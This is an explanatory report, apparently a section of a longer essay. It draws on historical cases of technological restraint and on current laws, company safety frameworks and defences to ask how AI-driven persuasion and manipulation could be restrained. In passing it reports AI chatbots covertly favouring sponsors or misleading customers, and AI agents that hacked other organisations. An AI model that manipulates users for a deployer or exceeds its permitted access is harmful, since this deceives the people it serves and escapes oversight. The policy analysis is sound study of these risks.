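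The technology with the largest potential benefit in the AI Impacts studies is geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the planet's environment to counter climate change. Aircraft could spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight. Jeffrey Heninger, in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone might have a net gain of about $10 billion a year, but none has tried.

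Scientists did much to stop geoengineering early. Until 2006, a taboo held journals to one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, broke the taboo, and by 2009 journals were publishing more than 50 a year. But most climate scientists still opposed geoengineering, which made public funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against specific experiments. Researchers tried to run two outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, and neither took place. Governments could therefore say, correctly, that nobody had measured the risks.

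This restraint has since weakened. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) describes growing investment in a once-marginal subject. Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the Stratosphere*, which is critical of the technology, reports that public funding grew significantly in 2025, led by a £57 million British research fund.

Nuclear power allows a better comparison, because neighbouring countries made different decisions about it. According to Heninger's study, France came to get about 70% of its electricity from reactors under a plan that the government announced without a parliamentary debate. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to revive nuclear power, 94% of voters rejected the attempt. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Angela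 Merkel's government decided to close Germany's plants.

According to estimates that Heninger cites, closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year to the cost of running the electricity system and $1.8 billion in climate damage. Air pollution from the replacement plants caused about 1,100 additional early deaths a year. The reductions in nuclear waste and accident risk were worth about $0.2 billion.

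The United States never decided to stop building nuclear plants. Regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger estimates that under different rules nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. At that difference, moving a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear power would save about $16 billion a year.

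The third study is about human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that such trials could have brought Covid-19 vaccines one to eight months sooner and saved 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. Quigley (2024) notes in *Why Restrict Medical Effective Altruism?* that many bioethicists objected to the trials. The first challenge trial of a Covid-19 vaccine came only after several vaccines had passed ordinary trials.

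Rick Korzekwa, who summed up the three studies in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), thinks regulators hold firm partly because of what people blame them for. If a review board approves a trial and a volunteer dies, people blame the board, but hardly anyone blames it for deaths that a faster vaccine would have prevented. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the rules would risk a fine and, far worse, its entire standing in medicine.

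### Giving up money and losing to a rival

These cases show that people will turn down technologies worth enormous sums. They're weaker evidence about competition, because few of the people who refused lost anything to a rival. If one country cooled the planet, most others would benefit without paying for it. Similar ethical rules applied to all the leading vaccine makers, so none of them could easily use a challenge trial to overtake the rest. In the model of two rivals, *g*, the amount a user takes from someone who abstains, can be close to zero even when a technology is worth trillions to the world.

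Korzekwa also finds it unclear who could have captured the value in these cases, so the temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Nuclear power is the best test of the three because German factories had to compete with French ones, but electricity is only one of a factory's costs.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, since a country without them may face an enemy that has them. President John F. Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts only ten that ever acquired them, although dozens could have. One of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Bombs need physical materials, which Vermeer considers far easier to govern than knowledge, and this helped limit their spread. Many countries that went without a bomb had an ally with one, which made refusing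 less dangerous.

### When competitors benefit from a ban

Cigarette advertising is closer to automated influence, because companies used it to change what people wanted and to take customers from one another. In 1969 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted 6 to 1 for a ban on cigarette commercials on television and radio, according to Time's *The Rising Battle over Cigarette Advertising*. The industry's spokesmen protested. But a few months later, according to Time's *Tobacco*, Philip Morris chairman Joseph Cullman told a Senate subcommittee that all nine American manufacturers were offering to voluntarily stop advertising on the air. In return, they wanted protection from antitrust law in case broadcasters sued them for acting together. Congress passed a ban, which took effect on 2 January 1971.

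The companies may have wanted a way out of a multipolar trap. Suppose two manufacturers each spend $20 million a year on commercials that only move smokers from one brand to the other. If both stop, they keep the same customers and save $20 million each. But if only one stops, it would lose customers to the other, and an agreement to stop together might be illegal. A ban makes both stop at once without an agreement.

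Economists have tried to measure whether this happened. Iwasaki and Tremblay (2009), in *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*, compared what the industry spent between 1963 and 2002 with the cheapest mix of labour, materials, machinery and advertising that could have produced the same sales. They estimated that the best amount of advertising for the industry as a whole was none. Broadcasting had carried about 70% of the industry's advertising messages before the ban. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found that the ban reduced competition among the companies.

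However, Bihari and Seldon (2006) found that the ban reduced the companies' market power, and studies of tobacco share prices disagree about whether it helped them. Motta (2011) shows in *Advertising bans* that, in theory, a ban should raise profits more when advertising brings in few new customers. Cigarette advertising seems to have brought in few by 1970, but that doesn't tell us how large the gain was.

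Any saving on advertising was also brief. Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, notes that the industry's advertising spending fell sharply but passed its old level within five years. The companies had moved to print, and later to coupons and payments to retailers. The ban held and cigarette commercials disappeared, but the companies kept competing wherever the law allowed.

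Smokers gained less than the ban's supporters had hoped. Broadcasters had been giving free airtime to anti-smoking messages to balance the cigarette commercials. After the ban, they aired far fewer of these messages. The political scientist Gideon Doron points out that cigarette consumption had been declining before 1971 and then began to increase. Saffer and Chaloupka's *Tobacco Advertising* (1999) found that comprehensive advertising bans can cut consumption by about 6%, while limited bans do little or nothing.

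A ban on chatbots that text voters might work in much the same way. Both parties could save money, but they would probably spend it on forms of influence the law still allowed.

### Hidden messages and automated calls

Subliminal advertising seems like a good precedent for restricting manipulation, because it is supposed to influence people through messages too brief to notice. In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen and that sales had jumped. The public was alarmed, and American broadcasters soon barred the technique. In 1974 the FCC declared it contrary to the public interest, and British broadcasting law forbids it.

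But Vicary admitted in 1962 that he had collected too little data to be meaningful. Later experiments found small effects at most, mainly on people who already wanted something, such as a drink when thirsty. Reason, a libertarian magazine, calls the idea pseudoscientific. Advertisers therefore gave up almost nothing by obeying, which is little evidence that they would give up a method that worked. Their obedience does suggest that a ban on hidden influence is easiest to get while companies believe they have little to lose. If covert persuasion by assistants is as weak as Velez and colleagues found, AI companies might accept a ban on it more readily now than later.

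Automated calls work for some callers. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls with artificial or recorded voices and lets people sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. A bank or shop with an address and assets has good reason to take that risk seriously. But internet calling later made calls almost free and let callers fake their numbers. YouMail, a company that sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion automated calls in 2019, including legal ones such as appointment reminders.

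Suppose a fraudster makes a million calls at a tenth of a cent each, for $1,000 in total. If one person in 100,000 falls for the scam and loses $500, the fraudster collects $5,000. The calls are profitable even if almost everyone hangs up. A fine changes this only if the authorities can find the caller, who may be in another country.

Congress responded in 2019 by putting more of the burden on telephone companies, which had to start checking whether callers were using false numbers. Telephone companies are far less numerous than fraudsters and can't easily hide. This gives the authorities someone to hold responsible, though it hasn't ended the calls.

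### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the clearest failure of restraint. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969. In 1972 the two superpowers and many other countries signed a convention against developing, producing or stockpiling them. The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

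The Soviet government then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons and worked on antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Much of the equipment could also make vaccines, so satellite photographs couldn't show what a factory was for.

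In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret until insiders revealed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Two years later, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

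Korzekwa calls this the best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider unethical. Fear seems to have been part of the motive. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement. Without inspections, the Americans had no easy way to convince them.

The United States gave up biological weapons and kept to that decision while its main rival, the Soviet Union, was building them. It doesn't seem to have lost anything as a result. It still had nuclear weapons, and its officials doubted that biological weapons would be of much use in battle. The treaty banning them failed to restrain the Soviet Union, but a competitor with other strengths could comply even when its rival cheated.

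### Were they really refusals?

Sceptics can say that many of these technologies were not very good, so rejecting them took no restraint. The electric car is the most disputed example. Maas writes that electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then declined because people saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Critics answer that batteries were too weak and have improved enormously only in recent decades.

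The two explanations overlap, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they suited short trips and didn't need a hand crank. Businesses presumably cared less about looking masculine, yet hauliers still chose petrol and then diesel for long journeys, while British dairies used electric milk floats on short rounds for much of the twentieth century. So range seems to have mattered a great deal by itself, and the early electric car is probably better described as a limited product than as one people turned down.

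The same objection doesn't apply to every case. Maas warns that people looking back at an abandoned technology tend to assume it was never viable. One way to test that assumption is to check whether anyone else used the technology successfully. France's nuclear reactors, for example, ran for decades next door to Germany's.

Refusal can also make a technology worse. Korzekwa explains that reactors were getting cheaper as countries built more of them, until regulation and protest slowed construction around 1970 and builders lost the chance to learn. Heninger uses one set of American estimates that puts electricity from a new nuclear plant at $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour and electricity from onshore wind at $26 to $54. A government that declines to build a reactor at those prices may only be saving money. But South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so the high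 American price partly results from earlier decisions.

AI influence would not stay primitive in this way. Developers would continue to improve language models for programming, research and office work even if it were illegal to use them to sell products. Anyone who later broke the law would have a much more persuasive model than the ones legislators had banned.

Another version of the objection is that refusals only delay a technology. That may prove true of geoengineering, and competition over AI is now weakening restraint on nuclear power. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that the US government is using the idea of an AI race with China to justify discarding nuclear safety limits. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, make a similar criticism. Both oppose the policy, but the pattern they describe fits Dafoe's theory well, since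 a country is giving up an old restraint for fear of a rival.

A long delay still matters. If both American parties avoided AI-generated attack ads for only ten years, the delay would cover five congressional elections and give voters and researchers time to learn what the ads do. Delays count against the idea that nobody's decisions make any difference, though they don't refute the view that capture will come in the end.

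### What made restraint hold

Six cases can't establish a law, especially since they were chosen for being interesting. Still, the failures differ from the successes in ways that make sense.

| Technology | Who had to hold back | Could others see a breach? | What a breach would gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | A few large countries | Yes | A cooler climate, shared with others | No country has deployed it, but research is growing |
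| Nuclear power in Germany | One government | Yes | Cheaper electricity | The plants closed |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | Drug companies and review boards | Yes | An earlier vaccine | They came too late to speed up the first vaccines |
| Cigarette commercials | Nine manufacturers | Yes, immediately | Rivals' customers | The ban held, and spending moved elsewhere |
| Automated calls | Anyone with a computer | Yes, but not who was calling | Cheap sales or fraud | Illegal calls continued in huge numbers |
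| Biological weapons | A few states | Rarely | An uncertain military advantage | The Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years |

Restraint is easier when there are few competitors, but that isn't enough. Only a few states could have built a large biological arsenal, and one of them cheated because it could hide the work. Illegal automated calls were easy to detect, since anyone who picked up the phone could hear them, but there were too many callers and no easy way to trace them.

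Automated influence has both problems. A small model on a laptop can be about as persuasive as a much larger one, and the Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on Reddit for months without users voicing any suspicion. No agreement will get every fraudster and foreign propagandist to hold back. Korzekwa points out that even a large data centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. A hidden instruction to favour a sponsor is even harder to spot from outside.

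A few companies, however, have the largest audiences. People come to ChatGPT themselves, so OpenAI doesn't have to find listeners as an anonymous account does. Like the telephone companies, these companies have known addresses and a lot to lose. They also have many employees who could reveal a secret instruction, as Pasechnik revealed a secret programme, but at much less personal risk.

The advantage seems small in politics, which is more encouraging for restraint. Eight weeks of covert argument barely moved people's views, and Democrats won the 2026 midterms with little AI advertising. A campaign that refuses these tools probably gives up less than Germany did when it closed its nuclear reactors. Shops may give up more, since a chatbot told to persuade made people more than twice as likely to choose a sponsored book. Uncertainty about whether a tool works can encourage adoption as well as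 restraint, because a campaign manager may buy one with only a 10% chance of working.

Norms have had mixed success at restraining technologies. The taboo on geoengineering worked because a small scientific community could keep the field from getting started. Korzekwa doubts that this would work for AI, where many people have already built careers. Maas adds that restraint seems to have been easier when a technology took a long time to build and had no profitable uses in the meantime, features that appear weaker or absent in AI. Voters' dislike of AI helped keep campaigns from using it in 2024, but in 2026 it restrained mainly one party.

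Norms also need someone to enforce them, preferably someone who doesn't profit from the technology. Review boards gain nothing when a drug company sells a vaccine, so they can reject a trial without losing money. But the people who decide how far an AI assistant may go in promoting a sponsor work for the company that would earn the money. Although current AI laws have begun to bring in outsiders, no outsider has to approve a change to a chatbot's instructions beforehand, as a review board does for a trial.

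Enforcement against automated influence can be useful without being perfect. Korzekwa worries that a single very powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, in which case even a record as good as nuclear power's would not be good enough. But the harm from automated influence, like the harm from spam, mostly grows with its volume. A rule that restrained the ten largest companies but missed a thousand small fraudsters would still protect most people's conversations, as long as none of the ten secretly broke it.

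## What could restrain AI influence now, and would it hold?

In the two-rival model, a party does 4 units better by using automated influence than by abstaining, whatever its rival does. It gets 14 instead of 10 if the rival abstains, and 7 instead of 3 if the rival uses influence too. Any measure that lowers the payoff from using influence by more than 4 units would be enough to stop both rivals, without making them any kinder.

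### Fines and the chance of being caught

If a regulator catches every party that uses influence, a fine slightly above 4 is enough to deter them. With a fine of 5, a party that uses influence alone gets 9, less than the 10 it would get by abstaining. If its rival uses influence, it gets 2 by using it too and 3 by abstaining. But regulators catch only some offenders, so deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. The table shows the fine needed at different chances of being caught, both in the model and for a mattress shop that gains $30,000 a month ($360,000 a year) by letting its bot mislead customers.

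| Chance of being caught | Fine needed in the model | Fine needed for a year of misleading mattress customers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | more than 4 | more than $360,000 |
| 50% | more than 8 | more than $720,000 |
| 10% | more than 40 | more than $3.6 million |
| 1% | more than 400 | more than $36 million |

The fines in the last two rows are too large for anyone to collect. A lone user in the model can lose at most the 14 units it has, so it has a reason to abstain only if its chance of being caught is above 4 in 14, or about 29%. Similarly, a fine of $36 million deters a shop that would go bankrupt at $1 million no more than a fine of $1 million would.

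Finding offenders therefore matters as much as punishing them. In July 2026, the European Union (EU) announced a team to enforce its AI rules and opened a confidential channel for tech workers to report illegal conduct, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). An employee could use the channel to report a hidden instruction to favour a sponsor.

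Fines work less well on campaigns. A candidate who cares only about finishing ahead values the lone user's lead of 14 − 3 = 11, so a penalty would have to remove more than 11 units from the user's total. Those units are votes, and a fine the campaign pays after the election doesn't remove any.

### Restraint without a regulator

Rivals who meet repeatedly can also punish each other. Suppose each abstains from using influence as long as the other does, but both use it forever once either has broken the truce. The party that breaks the truce gains 4 units immediately but loses 3 in every later round, because each party then gets 7 instead of 10.

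Suppose a party gives the next round a weight of *w* compared with this one, the round after that a weight of *w*², and so on. The later losses then add up to 3*w* + 3*w*² + 3*w*³ + …, which equals 3*w*/(1 − *w*). This sum is more than 4 when *w* is more than 4/7, or about 0.57, so a party that gives the next round more weight than that does better by keeping the truce.

Each party must also be able to see what the other does. If a breach stays secret for *n* rounds, the cheat gains 4 each round, and *w* to the power *n* must still be at least 4/7. If *n* is 12, *w* must be at least about 0.95. Even then restraint isn't guaranteed, since two parties that expect each other to use influence will both keep using it, and a false alarm can end a truce that both wanted.

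Large AI companies are fairly well suited to a truce of this kind because there are few of them, they expect to compete for years, and they can test each other's products. They can see immediately whether a rival's chatbot carries ads, but may need thousands of conversations to find out whether it has learned to favour sponsors. Politicians in their final campaign are less suited to a truce because they give almost no weight to future contests, as are anonymous fraudsters, who have no reputation to lose.

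*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two further problems with promises. The paper is about how the United States could reassure other countries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, but both problems apply to companies too. The gain from breaking a promise can grow until it outweighs consequences that once looked serious. The party that made the promise can also change, as when a country elects a new government or a company gets a new owner.

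### Europe's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act is the most direct legal attempt to restrain manipulative AI. It bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

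The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, so it can cover a bot that learned to deceive because its owner trained it to make sales. But a company has a defence if the effect was incidental and it took suitable precautions. The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, including honest advertising that appeals to people's emotions.

The condition of significant harm excludes a great deal, probably including a false deadline that sells someone a mattress. An older EU law on unfair commercial practices suits that case better, because an authority only has to show that the practice was likely to influence an average consumer's purchase.

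The AI Act is more likely to cover payday loans, because it separately bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of using AI to target people in poor areas with ads for predatory financial products. In Maier and colleagues' test, nearly all the models steered someone in financial trouble towards a very expensive loan, which looks similar.

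Political influence is harder to fit under the ban. If an assistant covertly argues for a basic income, a regulator would have to identify a significant harm in changing someone's mind about it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political targeting can significantly affect citizens without causing the significant harm that the ban requires. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), which reviews the ban, records a suggestion to prohibit AI-generated personas in political messaging. The Commission found that this use didn't appear to meet the threshold for a ban.

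The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and smaller businesses face whichever is lower, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). For a mattress shop with a turnover of $5 million, 7% is $350,000, slightly less than the $360,000 it gains from a year of misleading customers. The shop could therefore still profit even if it were certain to be caught once a year. Authorities can also order a company to correct or withdraw a system, which may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

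The manipulation ban has applied since February 2025, but authorities could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. In the Commission's review, member states reported that they had no practical experience with the ban. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). No fines under the ban are known so far.

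The Act's first major test concerns hacking by AI agents rather than AI influence. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission is looking into how OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents came to hack other organisations, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

### Testing models for manipulation

The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation". Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Those targets would include the legislator's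 aide who asks a chatbot about a scandal at the company that made it.

A company that signs the code agrees to assess each such model before release, decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, reduce them if they aren't, and tell the EU's AI Office what measures it takes. The drafters expected these duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

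The code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are legally binding. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Losing the European market would cost a large developer far more than most fines.

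The code's main weakness is that each company defines acceptable risk for itself. A company that wanted to sell influence could set a generous limit and stay within it. It would still have to measure what its model can do and show the result to someone outside the company, which no company had to do when Barnes and Kokotajlo first wrote about persuasive AI.

Assessing a model also misses much of what an assistant's owner controls. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, a home page that suggested conversations about money helped expose many more people to the covert argument, although the model was the same. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers the whole service, requiring the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their design creates for society. ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the list of services under these stricter rules on 31 August 2026,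 according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

### American laws on companion chatbots

US states have moved first, mainly to protect children. Twelve have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

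The limits on manipulation mostly protect minors. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, Washington's law restricts bots that build romantic bonds with minors or ask them to buy things to keep the relationship. These tactics resemble the guilt-inducing farewells De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps, but most of these laws offer adults who receive such farewells little beyond a reminder that the message came from a machine.

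Eleven of the twelve laws also make exceptions for bots used for business, so a mattress shop's bot would usually be exempt. Ordinary consumer law still forbids the shop from lying, but the new laws add no rules on how it may use a chatbot to sell.

California has gone furthest on inspection. Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, requires companies to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). From July 2027, a company that admits children must assess the risks of a new chatbot before releasing it and submit to independent audits. It must also switch off some features for children by default, including the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Auditors can examine instructions and records that customers never see, which raises the chance of catching a breach.

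*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that tech companies have tried to word these laws so that some of their main products are exempt. This is lobbying by people, like the other efforts to change AI policy, but it could leave the strictest rules on small companion apps and the loosest on the assistants with the largest audiences.

### What happened to Character.AI

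The clearest case of legal pressure on an AI companion company is that of Character.AI, and it began before most of these laws existed. The company lets people talk with bots that play fictional characters, celebrities and sometimes therapists. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that its bots had drawn a boy into an exploitative relationship and contributed to his suicide. Several states then investigated the company and found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

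Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, accusing the company of encouraging psychological manipulation, among other harms. The state is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). If a court counted one wilful violation for each of 10,000 children, the penalties would total $20 million. No court is known to have ruled on the claims.

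The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company cited high costs and potential litigation, so the lawsuits may have been only part of the cause. Still, the case suggests that legal claims can threaten an AI companion company's survival.

The bankruptcy also shows two limits of this kind of restraint. Claimants may never collect the full penalty from a bankrupt company. And Character.AI's restrictions on what minors could do on its platform were voluntary, so the states warned that a buyer could undo them. By November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the company's plan to auction its platform together with the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Those chats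 could be very useful for training a more persuasive companion.

### The companies' own rules

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage severe risks as their models improve. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and most such risk management is still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

The leading developers handle manipulation differently in their policies. Google DeepMind added it to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The company now watches for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. A model that approaches that level is supposed to trigger a review and extra safeguards.

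OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of four risks in the first version, published in 2023, and OpenAI had tested models for it before release. The new version focuses on severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To qualify, a risk must also be measurable, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its misuse investigations.

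These reasons are better than they may sound. A gradual shift in opinion isn't immediate, and the later evidence from Velez and colleagues suggests that a chatbot's influence in ordinary use is small. But tests before release can catch a problem that investigations would find only after people had been exposed to it. A few months later, the law, or the prospect of it, led OpenAI to sign the EU's code and so agree to assess harmful manipulation, a duty it had dropped from its own framework.

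In the same document, OpenAI says it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to announce any such change publicly, check that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Those conditions could prevent a race to the bottom, but a rival's conduct can still change what OpenAI considers safe enough.

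Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, has concentrated on weapons and on AI that speeds up AI research. The company deals with manipulation mainly in its usage policy, which bans deceptive political uses and targeting voters, and in the document that describes how Claude should behave. Under that document, Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, for instance through false urgency, even if the business deploying it asks for this. Claude should therefore refuse if a mattress shop tells it to invent a deadline. But it may comply if the shop only tells it to praise one mattress and sound lukewarm about the others. When Salvi and colleagues told Claude to promote sponsored books, it did so about as effectively as its competitors.

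Usage policies can also bind customers whom a regulator would struggle to find. OpenAI's rules forbid using its products for political campaigning, and the company can close an account without going to court. Campaigns still ran chatbots that texted voters in 2026, so they either used other suppliers' models or got around the rules.

Patell and Guest's two problems apply here. A company may break a rule and accept the loss of trust if income from sponsors grows large enough, and new managers may not value the rule at all. Both problems could also affect Anthropic's pledge to keep ads out of Claude. Company rules are more dependable when a law or contract makes breaking them expensive.

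### Agreements to slow down

AI companies have begun to discuss mutual restraint openly, but so far the discussion has been about the pace of AI development rather than AI's influence on people. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed his call.

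In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning leading companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

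Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company seems to have given up an advantage without waiting for its rivals, but the effect may be very small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate covers only Anthropic's delay, and restraint by every leading company might achieve more.

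An agreement among all of them could violate antitrust law, which forbids some agreements between competitors that reduce competition. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

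The companies could keep all these promises and still let sponsors shape their chatbots' answers. Slower development would give researchers and legislators more time to study AI's influence, but it wouldn't change how existing models influence people. An agreement to refuse sponsored answers would address influence directly, but it would also restrict something advertisers want to buy, so it might look more like a cartel than an agreement about safety tests would. Cigarette manufacturers worried about looking like a cartel when they offered to stop advertising on television. A law that bound every company would avoid this problem.

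### Helping people defend themselves

Defences instead reduce *g*, the amount a competitor using influence takes from a rival who abstains. With *c* and *d* each at 1, influence stops being worthwhile for a shop once *g* falls from 6 to below 2, so a defence would have to block more than two-thirds of the gain. For a candidate who cares only about being ahead, *g* would have to fall below 0.5, which means blocking more than eleven-twelfths of the gain.

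Disclosure alone seems to fall far short of that. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages written by AI. Most people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made the messages no less persuasive. In the book experiment, "Sponsored" labels and a warning barely changed how many people chose a promoted book. A warning that the model was biased against the listener's party worked better but still left most of the effect.

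Disclosure may still be useful even if it doesn't protect the person in the conversation. Once people know that a company's bot is speaking, they know whom to blame, and journalists and regulators can examine it, so misconduct is more likely to be caught. The EU has required companies to disclose AI interactions and mark AI-generated content since August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

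Proof of personhood is meant for places where bots pretend to be people. In 2024, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials". A trusted body would give each person one credential, which they could use to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. A forum that required one could have made it much harder for the Zurich researchers to pose as several strangers, or for someone to run 400 accounts in defence of Nvidia.

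But the credential shows only that a person holds the account. That person could still paste in AI-written arguments or rent the account to a campaign. No field experiments seem to have tested whether such credentials reduce influence. People who can't get one, or who fear their government will use the system to track them, might also lose a place to speak.

AI that checks claims has better evidence behind it, though the results are mixed. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In another 2024 experiment, DeVerna and colleagues gave people ChatGPT's verdicts on news headlines. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but people didn't become significantly better at telling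 true from false. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, people believed it less.

A checker can also fail when people most need it. A careful voter might have tried to check the fabricated accusation against Talarico by asking the same chatbots that repeated it.

Shoppers may be easier to protect from AI influence than people reading news. In Maier and colleagues' test, a neutral comparison table nearly ended the steering. Few customers will think to ask for one, but an AI assistant acting for the customer could ask every time. This works only if the assistant puts its user's interests first, so people who pay for their assistant may be better protected than people whose assistant is funded by ads.

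Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* argues generally for building defences early, because people can rarely stop a technology forever but can influence the order in which technologies arrive. A good comparison assistant that reaches shoppers before most shops have persuasive bots would make those bots less worth buying. If it arrives ten years later, it will have to compete with companies that already depend on income from the bots.

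### Where the restraints are weakest

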